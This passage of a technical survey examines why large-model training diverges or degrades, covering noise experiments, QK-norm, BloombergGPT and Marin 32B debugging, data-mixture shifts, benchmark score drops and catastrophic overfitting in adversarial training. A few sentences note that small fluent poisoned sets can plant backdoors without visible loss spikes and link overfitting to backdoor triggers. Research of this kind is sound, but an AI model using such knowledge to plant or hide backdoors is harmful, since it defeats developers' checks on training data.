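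The researchers counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps, so short spikes didn't count. Four 1.3-billion-parameter runs with 15% noise differed only in their random seed. Two diverged, one spiked and recovered, and one trained smoothly. The researchers counted the last two as stable.

Because divergence depends so much on the seed, they ran each setting with 20 seeds and reported the share of runs that diverged. Comparing one clean run with one noisy run, the usual evidence in this field, could easily have led to the wrong conclusion.

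| Model | Share of noise | Runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|
| Every size tested | 0% | 0 of 20 |
| 540 million parameters, 10 layers | 30% | 0 of 20 |
| 540 million parameters, 10 layers | 70% | 20 of 20 |
| 2.5 billion parameters, 35 layers | 5% | 3 of 20 |

The jump from no failures at 30% to 20 out of 20 at 70% is far too large to be chance. The clean runs used the same settings and none diverged, so this is clear evidence that bad data can make training fail.

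The 35-layer result is less certain. Three of that model's 40 clean and noisy runs diverged, and all three were noisy. If noise made no difference, the probability that three diverging runs would all be noisy is about 12%. But more noise led to more failures at every model size.

Adding layers made divergence much more common, whereas making a 10-layer model four times as wide had only a limited effect. This is relevant to real models because OLMo 2 7B has 32 layers, while the 540-million-parameter model has only 10. The researchers also tested mixture-of-experts models, which might have diverged more often if one expert received most of the noise, but they diverged about as often as ordinary models.

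The share of noise stayed the same throughout training, so the batches just before a run diverged were, on average, no noisier than any others. An engineer who compared them with earlier batches would have found nothing unusual and might have wrongly ruled out the data as the cause. Bekman and Foreman's observation that the batch before a spike usually looks normal is therefore compatible with bad data, provided that the bad data are spread throughout the training set.

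### Five noise tokens or 200,000

The type of noise mattered as well as the amount. Zhang and colleagues kept the noise share at 55% in the 540-million-parameter model and varied the noise vocabulary from five tokens to the model's full 200,000. Training diverged more often when the noise vocabulary was smaller. Noise in real web data often has a small vocabulary, such as hash codes, which contain only digits and a few letters.

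The choice of the five tokens made almost no difference, whether they were common ones that each appear about 12 million times in the clean text or ones that never appear in it. Inserting noise between the original tokens caused more failures than overwriting them.

Noise from five tokens should be easier for a model to predict. If the model recognizes the noise and gives each of the five tokens a probability of one fifth, its loss on them is $\ln 5$, or 1.6 nats. With 200,000 equally likely tokens, the lowest average loss it can achieve is 12.2 nats. The five-token noise is therefore more dangerous even though its achievable loss is lower, which is another reason not to search for bad data by looking for high losses.

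Zhang and colleagues do not explain why a small noise vocabulary is worse, but the counts suggest a reason. A run contains about 5.2 billion tokens in total. At a noise share of 55%, these are the approximate counts for each noise token:

| Noise vocabulary | Occurrences as noise per batch | Occurrences as noise per run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 28,600 | 570 million |
| 200,000 tokens | 0.7 | 14,300 |

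When the noise is drawn from five tokens, even a token that appears 12 million times in the clean text is noise in about 98% of its occurrences. The model can therefore learn to recognize noise from the token alone, and training strongly favors this because ignoring the noise reveals the original text. The obvious way to ignore the noise tokens is to give them almost no attention, which requires large differences between attention logits. Training may push the logits up until attention becomes unstable.

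When the noise uses the full vocabulary, a common word in it looks the same as that word in real text, so the model can't learn to ignore the noise based on the token alone. Gradients from the noise are also spread over 200,000 tokens instead of accumulating on five.

This explanation also accounts for the other two results. The choice of tokens hardly matters because any five would appear almost entirely as noise. Overwriting is less harmful because it destroys part of the original text, so the model gains less by ignoring the noise. The researchers found that attention logits grew in the noisy runs because the query and key vectors got longer. But they did not test whether the model was learning to ignore the noise, so this part remains a hypothesis.

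OLMo 2's repeated n-grams, the repeated tokens in Mellum 2's data and the most harmful noise in this experiment all have very little variety. An engineer looking for the text that caused a spike could start by counting the distinct tokens in each sequence, which takes little compute and doesn't depend on the state of the model.

### An earlier experiment in which noise did little

A year earlier, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) had reported more reassuring results in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on web text containing 1%, 5% or 20% random noise. Training did not collapse at any noise level. The loss on clean validation text was only 0.2% higher with 5% noise than without noise, and about 1% higher with 20% noise.

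Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of noise. Ru and colleagues drew their noise from GPT-2's whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but made roughly 100 tokens more frequent to imitate real garbage. Zhang's results do show that noise with a large vocabulary is less dangerous than noise with a small one.

But the type of noise may not be the main reason. Zhang's 540-million-parameter model never diverged at 30% noise, even with only five noise tokens. Ru and colleagues used a model less than a quarter of that size and at most 20% noise, so it would probably have been stable with any kind of noise. The two results therefore don't really conflict.

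The two studies also placed the noise differently. Ru and colleagues treat their dataset as clean text with separate stretches of garbage added. Their mathematical explanation assumes that a passage of garbage never looks like the beginning of a real text, so a model can learn to handle the two separately, much as it handles two languages. Zhang and colleagues scattered noise through every document, so their model had to predict real words amid the noise.

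Ru and colleagues also tested noise concentrated on a narrower part of the vocabulary, with about 95% of it falling on some 2,000 tokens. At the same 5% share, this noise raised the loss on clean text less than evenly spread noise did. Narrower noise is easier to learn, which lowers the average loss, but in Zhang's experiments a narrower vocabulary made divergence more likely. A type of noise that has little effect on the loss of a stable run may therefore still cause a larger or deeper model to diverge.

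The model may still have been harmed. When used to classify texts, the model trained on the narrower noise averaged 69.8% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for the clean model. This drop is not very reliable, since it appeared with a linear classifier but not with a small neural network.

### Telling noisy data from a high learning rate

Zhang and colleagues found that engineers can use attention logits to tell whether bad data or a high learning rate made training diverge. Wortsman and colleagues had already used these logits to predict failures at high learning rates.

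They trained 540-million-parameter models in two groups, with 20 seeds per setting. One group used clean data and learning rates from 0.0325 to 0.0525. The other used a learning rate of 0.0185 and 30% to 70% noise. They chose these ranges so that the two groups diverged about equally often. They then recorded the largest attention logit in each model at step 1,000, when the earliest divergence occurred.

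| Largest attention logit at step 1,000 | Clean data, high learning rate | Noisy data, lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1,800 | No divergence | No divergence |
| About 1,800 to 4,000 | No divergence | Some or all runs diverged |
| Above about 4,000 | Some or all runs diverged | Never reached |

Noise-driven divergence began once the largest logit passed about 1,800, and divergence from a high learning rate began at about 4,000. If a run diverges with a largest logit of 2,500, for example, noisy data are the more likely of the two causes. The same thresholds held for models with 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters and for a mixture-of-experts model. Weight size also helps distinguish the two causes, because higher learning rates made the weights grow and more noise did not.

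The thresholds apply to configurations, each a set of training settings repeated with many seeds. A configuration above its threshold had at least one run that diverged. All the runs that diverged were above the threshold, but so were some stable runs, so a high logit in a single run does not prove that it will fail. Most developers of large models can afford only one run, which makes the test less useful to them.

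The exact values are also specific to this setup. Wortsman and colleagues had found a threshold of about 10,000 for high learning rates, two and a half times as high as the one here, because they measured at step 2,000 in longer runs with a longer warm-up. A developer would need to find the thresholds for their own model by deliberately making smaller versions of it fail. Even then, a measurement at step 1,000 may be of little use for predicting a failure at step 200,000.

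The test also compares only two causes. Nobody has shown how large the logits would be in a run that failed because of a faulty chip or a rounding error, so a value of 2,500 does not rule those out. If a run had both noisy data and a high learning rate, its logits might pass 4,000, and an engineer would then blame the learning rate and leave the noise in the data.

### QK-norm and stable training on bad data

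When Zhang and colleagues added QK-norm to the 540-million-parameter model, no runs diverged, even at 70% noise, where all 20 had diverged without it. This is strong evidence that the noise causes divergence through the attention logits, which QK-norm keeps small.

A stable loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the data are clean. With QK-norm, a model can train without diverging on text that is more than two-thirds garbage, so using it removes one of the few obvious signs of bad data. OLMo 2, OPEN-1B, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 all use QK-norm.

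Even among the runs without QK-norm that stayed stable, those with more noise had a higher loss on clean tokens. A developer would notice this only by comparing the run with one on cleaner data, because steady noise raises the whole loss curve without creating a spike. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend cleaning the data where possible, and using QK-norm where that isn't possible.

### How far the noise results apply

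The learning rate in the noise experiments, 0.0185, was high, but it is less extreme than it looks because Zhang and colleagues used a scheme that lowers the rate for most weights as a model gets wider. In the usual version of that scheme, most weights in a model as wide as OLMo 2 7B would have a rate of about 0.0012, roughly four times the rate Walsh and colleagues used.

The learning rate in the noisy runs was also not far below the level at which models fail without noise. Clean models began to diverge at a learning rate between 0.0325 and 0.0525, about two to three times the rate in the noisy runs. The noise may have destabilized models that were already close to diverging. At a lower learning rate, the same amount of noise might have no effect, or it might take longer than the experiment's 20,000 steps to cause a failure.

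The noise was also artificial, because finding enough genuine random noise in web data would have taken Zhang and colleagues too much computation. The OLMo team found that real garbage tends to fill whole documents or long passages, and it rarely appears every few words within good text. The experiment also counted only lasting divergence, so it provides little evidence about how often noise causes the brief spikes that engineers most commonly see.

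These results are hard to apply to poisoning mainly because they involve so much noise. The lowest share known to have caused a divergence was 5%, and the small model diverged only with more than 30%. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, and those examples can be fluent text with no repetition for a filter to catch.

Small, deliberate changes to the data can also leave training undisturbed. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) altered parts of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's training data to run several experiments at once. Neither the loss nor the gradient norm had any significant spikes. Even after 70% of training, the loss rose and fell from batch to batch in the same pattern as the original model's.

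## BloombergGPT and Marin 32B: data order, changed mixtures and software faults

Good text can also disturb a loss curve if the model trains on it in an unfortunate order or if the proportions of its sources change. The BloombergGPT and Marin 32B teams both suspected this while also dealing with faults in the model itself. Both published their failed attempts along with the ones that worked.

### BloombergGPT's first run, in date order

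Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained a language model with 50.6 billion parameters on financial documents and general text. An appendix to *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes the training. For the first run, the engineers sorted the financial documents by month, starting in 2007. They wanted newer facts to override older ones, and the model to do best on recent text, which it would handle in use.

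The validation text came from 2022, so the validation loss was far above the training loss, as the engineers had expected. After a week, both losses had stalled. The validation loss improved only slightly between steps 15,000 and 20,000, and hardly at all after that.

The date order made the stall hard to interpret. In a well-shuffled run, every batch is a sample of the same text, so a flat training loss means that the model has more or less stopped improving. In date order, the text keeps changing, and the loss can stay flat while the model is still learning if newer documents are harder to predict. The engineers thought the problem might resolve itself once the training text caught up with the validation text. But they would have had to train for many steps without a usable signal, and they could have missed other faults. They started again with shuffled data.

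The validation loss then improved much faster. The engineers did not conclude from this that date order had hurt the first run, because the second run soon developed a problem that might have affected the first one too.

### A normalization weight that changed direction

About 12,000 steps into the second run, the gradient norm began to climb steadily, with occasional spikes. Some of those spikes coincided with sudden jumps in the validation loss, and the training loss seemed to be levelling off again. The engineers made four attempts to rescue the run:

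| Attempt | Starting point | Peak learning rate | Gradient norm limit | Output layer calculated in FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.1 | Step 10,800 of the second run | 0.00008 | 1.0 | No |
| v1.2 | Step 20,100 of v1.1 | 0.00006 | 0.3 | No |
| v1.3 | Step 10,800 of the second run | 0.0001 | 1.0 | Yes |
| v1.4 | Step 12,000 of v1.3 | 0.00006 | 0.3 | Yes |

The engineers also improved the shuffling. The second run had mixed only a few randomly chosen files at a time, whereas all four attempts fully shuffled the text that the model had not yet seen. The gradient norm still rose again or showed early signs of rising. The engineers stopped the attempts early to save time, so one of them might have recovered. But two attempts started from a point before the trouble began, and better shuffling did not help them, so the order of the data is a less likely cause.

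The engineers then plotted the size of each group of weights. The learnable multipliers in the first block's input normalization layer stood out. They started at 1 and shrank until about step 12,000, then abruptly began to grow. The engineers called this bend the elbow, and it appeared just as the gradient norm started to rise.

While investigating it, they found a bug. Developers usually exempt these multipliers from weight decay, but Bloomberg's software did not. At each step, decay multiplies a weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. With the second run's learning rate of 0.0001 and the coefficient of 0.1 that Bloomberg used later, decay alone would have changed a multiplier of 1 over 12,000 steps to

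$$(1 - 0.0001 \times 0.1)^{12{,}000} \approx 0.89$$

The bug can therefore explain why the multipliers shrank, but not why they started to grow. If anything, it made the elbow more puzzling, because the multipliers grew despite the bug's constant downward pull.

For the third run, the engineers started from scratch with eleven changes. They corrected the weight decay, kept full shuffling, lowered the learning rate, lengthened the warm-up, changed the random seed and restored a normalization layer they had removed from the model's input. This run trained smoothly for 42 days. *BloombergGPT* does not identify which change was decisive, and the elbow remains unexplained.

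### A validation set from a single month

After 48 days, the validation loss had not improved for a week. This time the engineers also questioned their measurement, because the validation set contained only text from July 2022, while the training data ran from 2007 to June 2022. They made a second validation set from the last 105 million tokens of the shuffled training data, which the model had not yet seen, and evaluated saved checkpoints on both sets. The losses below are converted from the reported perplexities (perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss). The last two columns give accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and on part of BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

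| Step | Loss, July 2022 | Loss, whole period | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99,300 | 2.132 | 2.152 | 37.8% | 43.6% |
| 115,500 | 2.116 | 2.132 | 38.8% | 43.1% |
| 126,600 | 2.121 | 2.128 | 37.9% | 42.4% |
| 133,200 | 2.122 | 2.126 | 37.0% | 42.3% |

After step 115,500, the loss on the July text rose by 0.006 nats, while the loss on text from the whole period fell by the same amount. The model was still getting better at predicting the kind of text it was training on. But accuracy on both benchmarks fell slightly, so the choice of validation text was probably not the whole problem.

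The engineers went back to step 115,500, reshuffled the remaining data and cut the learning rate by a third. The validation loss improved at once, then flattened again. Since they changed the data order and the learning rate together, the improvement doesn't show which change helped. Further cuts to the learning rate led to the same flattening, and they ended training with about 20% of the data unused.

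### Marin 32B: spikes that stopped with QK-norm

Marin is an open project that began at Stanford University and publishes its data, code and logs. Its engineers start training early and change the settings during the run when something goes wrong. In 2025 they trained a model with 32 billion parameters, mostly on the web collection Nemotron-CC. One researcher kept the run going through the summer, according to the team's post *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025).

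Marin 32B had the same dimensions as OLMo 2 32B but did not use QK-norm. Marin's 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had both trained smoothly without it. The 32B model's loss spiked much more often, although it recovered quickly at first. According to Marin's retrospective, some outside observers thought the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes were acceptable.

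The engineers noticed that an unusually large update to the weights always came before a spike, so most of their remedies tried to limit or skip such updates:

| Remedy | Introduced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the gradient norm to 0.2 instead of 1.0 | Step 56,400 | Spikes continued |
| Shrinking updates more than two standard deviations above the recent average | About step 72,200 | Spikes continued, perhaps less severely |
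| Skipping such updates | During the first 80,000 steps | Spikes continued |
| Rebuilding the optimizer's state | Restart at step 80,000 | Stable for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
| Replacing Adam with Muon, a newer optimizer | Restart at step 80,000 | Spiked slightly later, then the loss kept rising |
| Adding QK-norm | Restart at step 80,000 | Spikes stopped |

A configuration mistake switched off the limit on updates from about step 74,000 to step 80,000. According to the retrospective, this may have contributed to the worse instability that followed. The loss then rose slightly in what Marin's report on the spikes calls the "Bad Spike", but it settled at a higher level than before, and the engineers did not know why. Skipping the step where the spike happened did not help.

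To add QK-norm, the Marin team kept the existing weights and optimizer state and raised the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps. The loss was higher at first because the attention layers had to adjust. It caught up after 6.5 billion tokens according to the spike report, or about 10 billion according to the retrospective. That is 200 to 300 steps at Marin's batch size. The model then trained for another 80,000 steps on the same kind of data.

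Marin concluded that the cause was in the attention layers, not the optimizer's state, and the failure of the other restarts supports this. However, QK-norm's success is weak evidence on whether the data played a part, because Zhang and colleagues found that QK-norm also prevented divergence on text full of random noise. According to the retrospective, the Llama 3 team apparently trained much larger models without QK-norm, so different settings might also have worked.

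### The shift near step 190,000

At step 160,000, the engineers began the final phase, in which they gradually lowered the learning rate and drew 30% of the mixture from sources they considered high quality. Near step 190,000, the training loss jumped again and stayed at the new level until the phase ended, although the jump had looked like the start of a spike.

The validation losses did not change. If damaged weights had caused the jump, the validation losses should have risen too, so the engineers suspected that the training text had become harder, as often happens when a team changes the mixture. But they had not changed the mixture at that point, so they looked at the shuffling.

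Their software chose the next document with a formula. In a dataset of $N$ documents, the document in position $x$ of the new order was

$$p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N$$

where $a$ and $N$ have no common factor. This guarantees that every document appears exactly once, and the software can calculate any position without storing the whole order. The weakness is that consecutive positions are always $a$ documents apart. Suppose a dataset has a million documents and $a$ is 7. The first 8,192 documents then all come from the first 6% of the file. If the file is sorted by topic or website, the model gets one topic or website at a time. A value of $a$ just below $N$ causes the same problem in reverse.

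The engineers replaced the formula with a Feistel network, a scrambling method that also gives every document exactly one position. It splits the binary digits of $x$ into two halves, $L$ and $R$, and repeats the following step several times:

$$(L, R) \rightarrow (R,\; L \oplus F_k(R))$$

Here $F_k$ is a function that scrambles $R$ using a key $k$, and $\oplus$ gives 1 wherever two binary digits differ. After a few rounds, neighbouring positions map to widely separated documents.

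They then repeated the final phase from step 160,000, and the shift did not come back. According to the Google Open Source Blog, the new shuffle fixed the problem completely. However, the engineers had also replaced part of the mathematical text with a different collection, which made up about 12% of the new mixture, and added Python code around step 174,000. The rerun therefore does not isolate the effect of the shuffle.

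Poor shuffling is still the most likely explanation. The stable validation loss suggests that the training text had changed, and the old shuffling formula could have caused that without any planned switch. Even if one of the old mathematical datasets contained an unusual stretch, a good shuffle would have spread it over the whole phase. The engineers could test this explanation by using the old formula to list the documents on either side of the shift, then reading them.

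### How a new mixture changes the loss

A changed mixture can raise the training loss even when the model is exactly as good as before. If source $i$ makes up a share $s_i$ of the tokens and the model's average loss on it is $L_i$, the average training loss is

$$L = \sum_i s_i L_i$$

Suppose a model has an average loss of 1.0 on source A and 2.0 on source B. If 90% of the tokens come from A and 10% from B, the training loss is 1.1. If the developers change the mixture to 70% A and 30% B, the loss rises to 1.3 even though the model has not changed. This is an example of distribution shift, a change in the kind of data a model receives.

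The K2-Horizon flagship had a planned shift of this kind between its two training phases. *K2-Horizon* reports an average loss of 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of the first phase and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second. The new mixture contained more web text and replaced some of the source code with synthetic text containing reasoning about code. The optimizer reset at the same point and the gradual rise in the learning rate over the next 1,000 steps could also have contributed to the increase.

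The later losses suggest that the mixture caused most of the rise. A disturbance from restarting the optimizer should fade, but the loss was still 1.01 after 50,000 steps and 0.98 at the end of the phase. By then the model had trained on more than twice as many tokens as at the end of the first phase and had presumably improved. The K2 team warns that the loss levels in the two phases are not directly comparable.

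A planned change of mixture can also set off false alarms. The K2 team's monitor used fixed thresholds suited to a loss near 0.9. It sent an alert if the loss stayed above 0.95 for five steps and exceeded 0.99 at least once. An ordinary stretch of training in the second phase would have triggered an alert at the same thresholds. *K2-Horizon* notes that engineers must adjust them when the loss range changes.

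### Measuring the loss by source

Corrupted data can raise the average by exactly as much as a planned change. In the example above, suppose the mixture stays at 90% and 10%, but garbage gets into source B and raises its training loss from 2.0 to 4.0. The average again goes from 1.1 to 1.3. Engineers can tell the two cases apart by measuring the loss on each source, both on the training batches and on a fixed validation set that they know to be clean. Immediately after the change, the losses would be:

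| Cause | Average training loss | Training loss on A and B | Validation loss on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the change) | 1.1 | 1.0 and 2.0 | 1.0 and 2.0 |
| More text from B | 1.3 | 1.0 and 2.0 | 1.0 and 2.0 |
| Garbage in B | 1.3 | 1.0 and 4.0 | 1.0 and 2.0 |
| Damaged weights | 1.3 | 1.2 and 2.2 | 1.2 and 2.2 |

When the mixture changes, the loss on each source stays the same at first, and only each source's weight in the overall training loss changes. Garbage raises the training loss on the source that contains it. The validation loss on that source rises only later, if the garbage makes the model worse at predicting normal text. After a harmless change of mixture, engineers should therefore expect the validation loss on every source to hold steady or keep improving.

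The K2 team chose the mixture by running small experiments and evaluating them on held-out text from each category of data. Testing the flagship model on the same text just before and after the phase boundary would show how much of the jump from 0.88 to 1.10 came from the change in mixture.

Poor shuffling is harder to distinguish from garbage. Marin's software kept each dataset's share of the mixture constant, so the shift near step 190,000 must have come from within one or more datasets. The training loss on those datasets would have risen while the validation loss stayed the same, as in the row for garbage. Someone would have to read the documents to find out whether they were corrupted or just unusually similar to one another.

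The validation loss for a single source can also rise when nothing is wrong with the training data. Marin's retrospective on its 8B model reports that when the engineers lengthened the periods in which they temporarily lowered the learning rate, the loss fell on validation text from Wikipedia and general web pages but rose markedly on text from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. The engineers had not changed the training data. They eventually traced the rise to a space at the end of some validation texts. The training texts did not end with a space, and the model had come to give one a lower probability.

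Such a small difference matters most in short texts. If the final space has a loss of 10 nats, it adds 0.5 nats to the average for a 20-token message but only 0.005 for a 2,000-token article. A later change of mixture raised the 8B model's loss on one set of web pages, and the engineers again suspected formatting but did not investigate. It is worth checking which tokens account for the increase before blaming a source.

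### Test questions in the training data

Marin 32B's final phase did contain corrupted data, but the engineers found it through a benchmark score, not the loss. The first version of the finished model did well on most tests but scored about 22 percentage points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The result looked much more reasonable when the engineers presented the problems in a different format.

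The cause was a file of GSM8K test questions in the training data. The engineers had already corrected the software to leave it out, but the run used an older copy of the dataset that was still on the cluster. Training on test questions normally raises a score, but according to Marin's retrospective, the model had learned the questions without the calculation tags that the standard test includes, and the unexpected tags seem to have hurt its performance.

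When the engineers repeated the final phase without the contaminated file, the GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%. Some of that improvement may have come from the new mathematical text. The jump in the training loss had led the engineers to a problem with the shuffling, which they could have fixed without finding the test questions.

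## Sudden falls in validation scores without bad data

Marin 32B's poor GSM8K score led its engineers to a contaminated file. But one of the smaller K2-Horizon models had a score fall by 15 points or more between two checkpoints and then recover, with no known fault in the data. Since 2020, researchers who train image classifiers to resist attacks have studied a more complete collapse, from which the score does not recover.

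### Two benchmark scores at step 20,000

After pre-training, the 3.7B model went through mid-training on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text and longer documents. At step 20,000 of the 55,000-step first stage, the model scored about 28 percentage points lower than before on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and about 15 points lower on GSM8K. *K2-Horizon* reports no loss spike at that point. By the next evaluated checkpoint, both scores were higher than before the drop.

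The 375B flagship's scores on BBH and MBPP (a set of short programming tasks) had similar but milder falls during its last mid-training stage. Those scores also recovered by the next checkpoint, and the training loss did not noticeably change.

The K2 team describes these falls without proposing a cause. A high learning rate can make individual checkpoints erratic, and the 3.7B model was still training at roughly 70% of its peak rate at step 20,000. But the flagship's rate was 10% of its peak when its scores fell, so a high learning rate can't explain both cases.

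### How much a score varies by chance

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that its creators could have asked, so part of any score is luck. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is largest when $p$ is one half. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so its standard error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1{,}319}} \approx 0.014$$

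or 1.4 percentage points. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, which gives at most 0.5 points.

If the two checkpoints had answered separate sets of GSM8K questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be at most $\sqrt{2} \times 1.4$, or about 1.9 points. A fall of 15 points is nearly eight times that. Both checkpoints presumably answered the same questions, so an unlucky selection would have affected both scores and largely cancelled out in the difference. Chance in the choice of questions therefore can't explain the fall.

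Evaluation software sometimes samples each token from the model's probabilities, which adds another source of random variation to the score. The same formula gives an upper limit on this variation if the answers are independent.

Chance alone can cause small falls in validation scores. A team that evaluates a hundred checkpoints should expect two or three scores to be more than two standard errors too low. Any automatic check that reacts to falling scores, such as the validation checks some federated-learning systems use to reject poisoned updates, needs a threshold that allows for this variation.

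### How a change of format could lower both scores

The formula assumes that the model gets each question right or wrong independently. A single change in how the model writes its answers breaks that assumption, because it can affect hundreds of questions at once.

Grading software has to find the final number in each GSM8K response and the letter of the chosen option in each MMLU-Pro response. If the model writes the right answer in a form the software doesn't recognize, the answer counts as wrong. Suppose a model solves 85% of the problems and the software normally reads every answer. If 18% of the answers become unreadable, the score falls to about 70%, even though the model still solves 85% of the problems.

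A tiny change in the weights could be enough to make a validation score fall suddenly. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.51 to a token that begins an answer in the expected form and 0.49 to one that begins it in another form. If those probabilities swap, the loss on the expected token rises only from 0.67 to 0.71 nats, which would be too small to notice in a batch of 20 million tokens. But if the software always picks the most probable token, every answer with these probabilities switches to the other form. The next few thousand training steps could just as easily reverse the change.

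There are two reasons to suspect this in the 3.7B model. The K2 team ran both benchmarks without worked examples in the prompt, so the model had no sample answer to imitate. Mid-training was also introducing conversations and records of AI agents at work, written in a new chat format. Marin 32B's low GSM8K score was also much higher when its engineers presented the problems differently. But *K2-Horizon* does not link the falls to answer formats, and an evaluation error or a real but temporary loss of ability could also explain them. The team has published 68 checkpoints of this model along with its evaluation software. If the checkpoint from step 20,000 is among them, anyone could check by reading its answers.

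### Catastrophic overfitting

In the second case, the model really does lose an ability. An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing the pixels so slightly that a person would not notice. Adversarial training defends against this by training the classifier on altered images. For each image $x$ with label $y$, the software looks for the alteration $\delta$ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower that loss:

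$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to every pixel value. Researchers often set it to 8/255, which allows each colour value to change by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Finding the worst alteration exactly is impractical. The standard approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss and measures the gradient again after each one. Ten steps make training many times slower. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step instead:

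$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y;\theta)\big)$$

Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that one-step training can work if each attack starts from a random point within the limit. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their best one-step version took 12 minutes to train a classifier that labelled 46% of test images correctly under a strong PGD attack. Training with a seven-step attack took 69 minutes and reached 51%.

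Without the random start, the model's accuracy was 85% on unaltered images but 0% under the PGD attack. The model had been fairly robust earlier in training, then lost that robustness within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. The name is slightly misleading, because the model loses robustness on the training images too. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) explains that the model overfits to the weak attack, not to the dataset.

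*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a run in which accuracy on test images under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23. At the same time, accuracy under the one-step attack, the kind used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. That jump was a warning sign, although an engineer watching the training curve would have thought the run was going well.

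### Why the one-step attack stops working

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to the assumption behind FGSM. One large step finds the worst alteration only if the loss is roughly linear around the image, so that the direction that raises the loss at the start still raises it at the end. Suppose instead that the loss along the attack's path is

$$L(s) = 0.5 + \sin(\pi s)$$

where $s$ runs from 0 at the original image to 1 at the end of the full step. The slope at the start points uphill, so FGSM takes the full step and ends at a loss of 0.5, exactly where it began. An attack with smaller steps can stop halfway, where the loss is 1.5. Training on the FGSM image would then teach the model almost nothing about resisting attacks.

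To measure this curvature, they computed the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch in which robustness collapsed.

They found the same collapse in a network with only four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71, its value before the collapse. This is good evidence that the model had made its own loss surface too curved for the attack, although the researchers could not identify the responsible filters in larger networks.

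They also disputed Wong and colleagues' explanation that the random start helps by making the attacks more varied. A random start also makes the average alteration smaller, which keeps it closer to the region where the loss is linear. When training was stopped before any collapse, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4% accuracy under attack, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

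Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the two gradients point in different directions. These are average results over five runs on CIFAR-10, without early stopping:

| Training attack | Unaltered images, limit 8/255 | Under attack, limit 8/255 | Under attack, limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One step with random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| One step with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 28.9% |
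| Ten steps | 81.9% | 50.0% | 33.2% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both limits but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. All four methods used the same photographs and labels, and changing only the training method made the collapse appear or disappear. An engineer who saw a score fall from 40% to zero would therefore not have found the cause by looking for mislabelled images.

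### Watching the collapse batch by batch

Researchers have since proposed many other remedies, which *SORA* (2026) groups into types such as adding randomness and adapting the size of the attack's step. They have also looked for earlier signs of the collapse. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the attack beforehand lowers the loss on a few training images when it should raise it. One would expect this if the attack had begun to step over the peaks in the loss.

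In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% between two once-per-epoch measurements. The standard error on the 1,000 validation images was only about 1.6 points. Checkpoints saved every few dozen batches showed that most of the fall took about 75 batches. The directions of the one-step and multi-step attacks had begun to move apart 200 to 300 batches earlier, too short a period for once-per-epoch checks to catch reliably.

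In another series of checkpoints, Pan compared the weights with their running average, which changes more slowly and stayed robust. Moving gradually from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but reduced robustness by about 70%. Pan concludes that training does almost nothing to bring the weights back.

This suggested replacing the weights with their running average whenever validation accuracy under attack falls more than 8 points below its best. That threshold separates healthy runs, where the score never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, from collapsing runs, where the first abnormal fall was at least 9.6 points. Pan applied this rule to a stronger one-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs. With the rule, none of four runs collapsed, and average accuracy under a suite of strong attacks was 50.5%.

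Pan calculates that four successes in four runs would still be compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%, and the rule intervened in only one of those runs. That run provides better evidence. When Pan repeated it with a threshold of 10 points, the reset came an epoch later, when the average was already damaged too, and the final accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%. The rule also fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts along with the weights.

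*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats catastrophic overfitting and backdoors as forms of the same problem, which it calls trigger overfitting. In catastrophic overfitting, the trigger is presumably the pattern that the training attack adds to each image. A model could therefore learn to depend on a hidden pattern even if nobody poisoned its data.

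### Stale batch-normalization statistics

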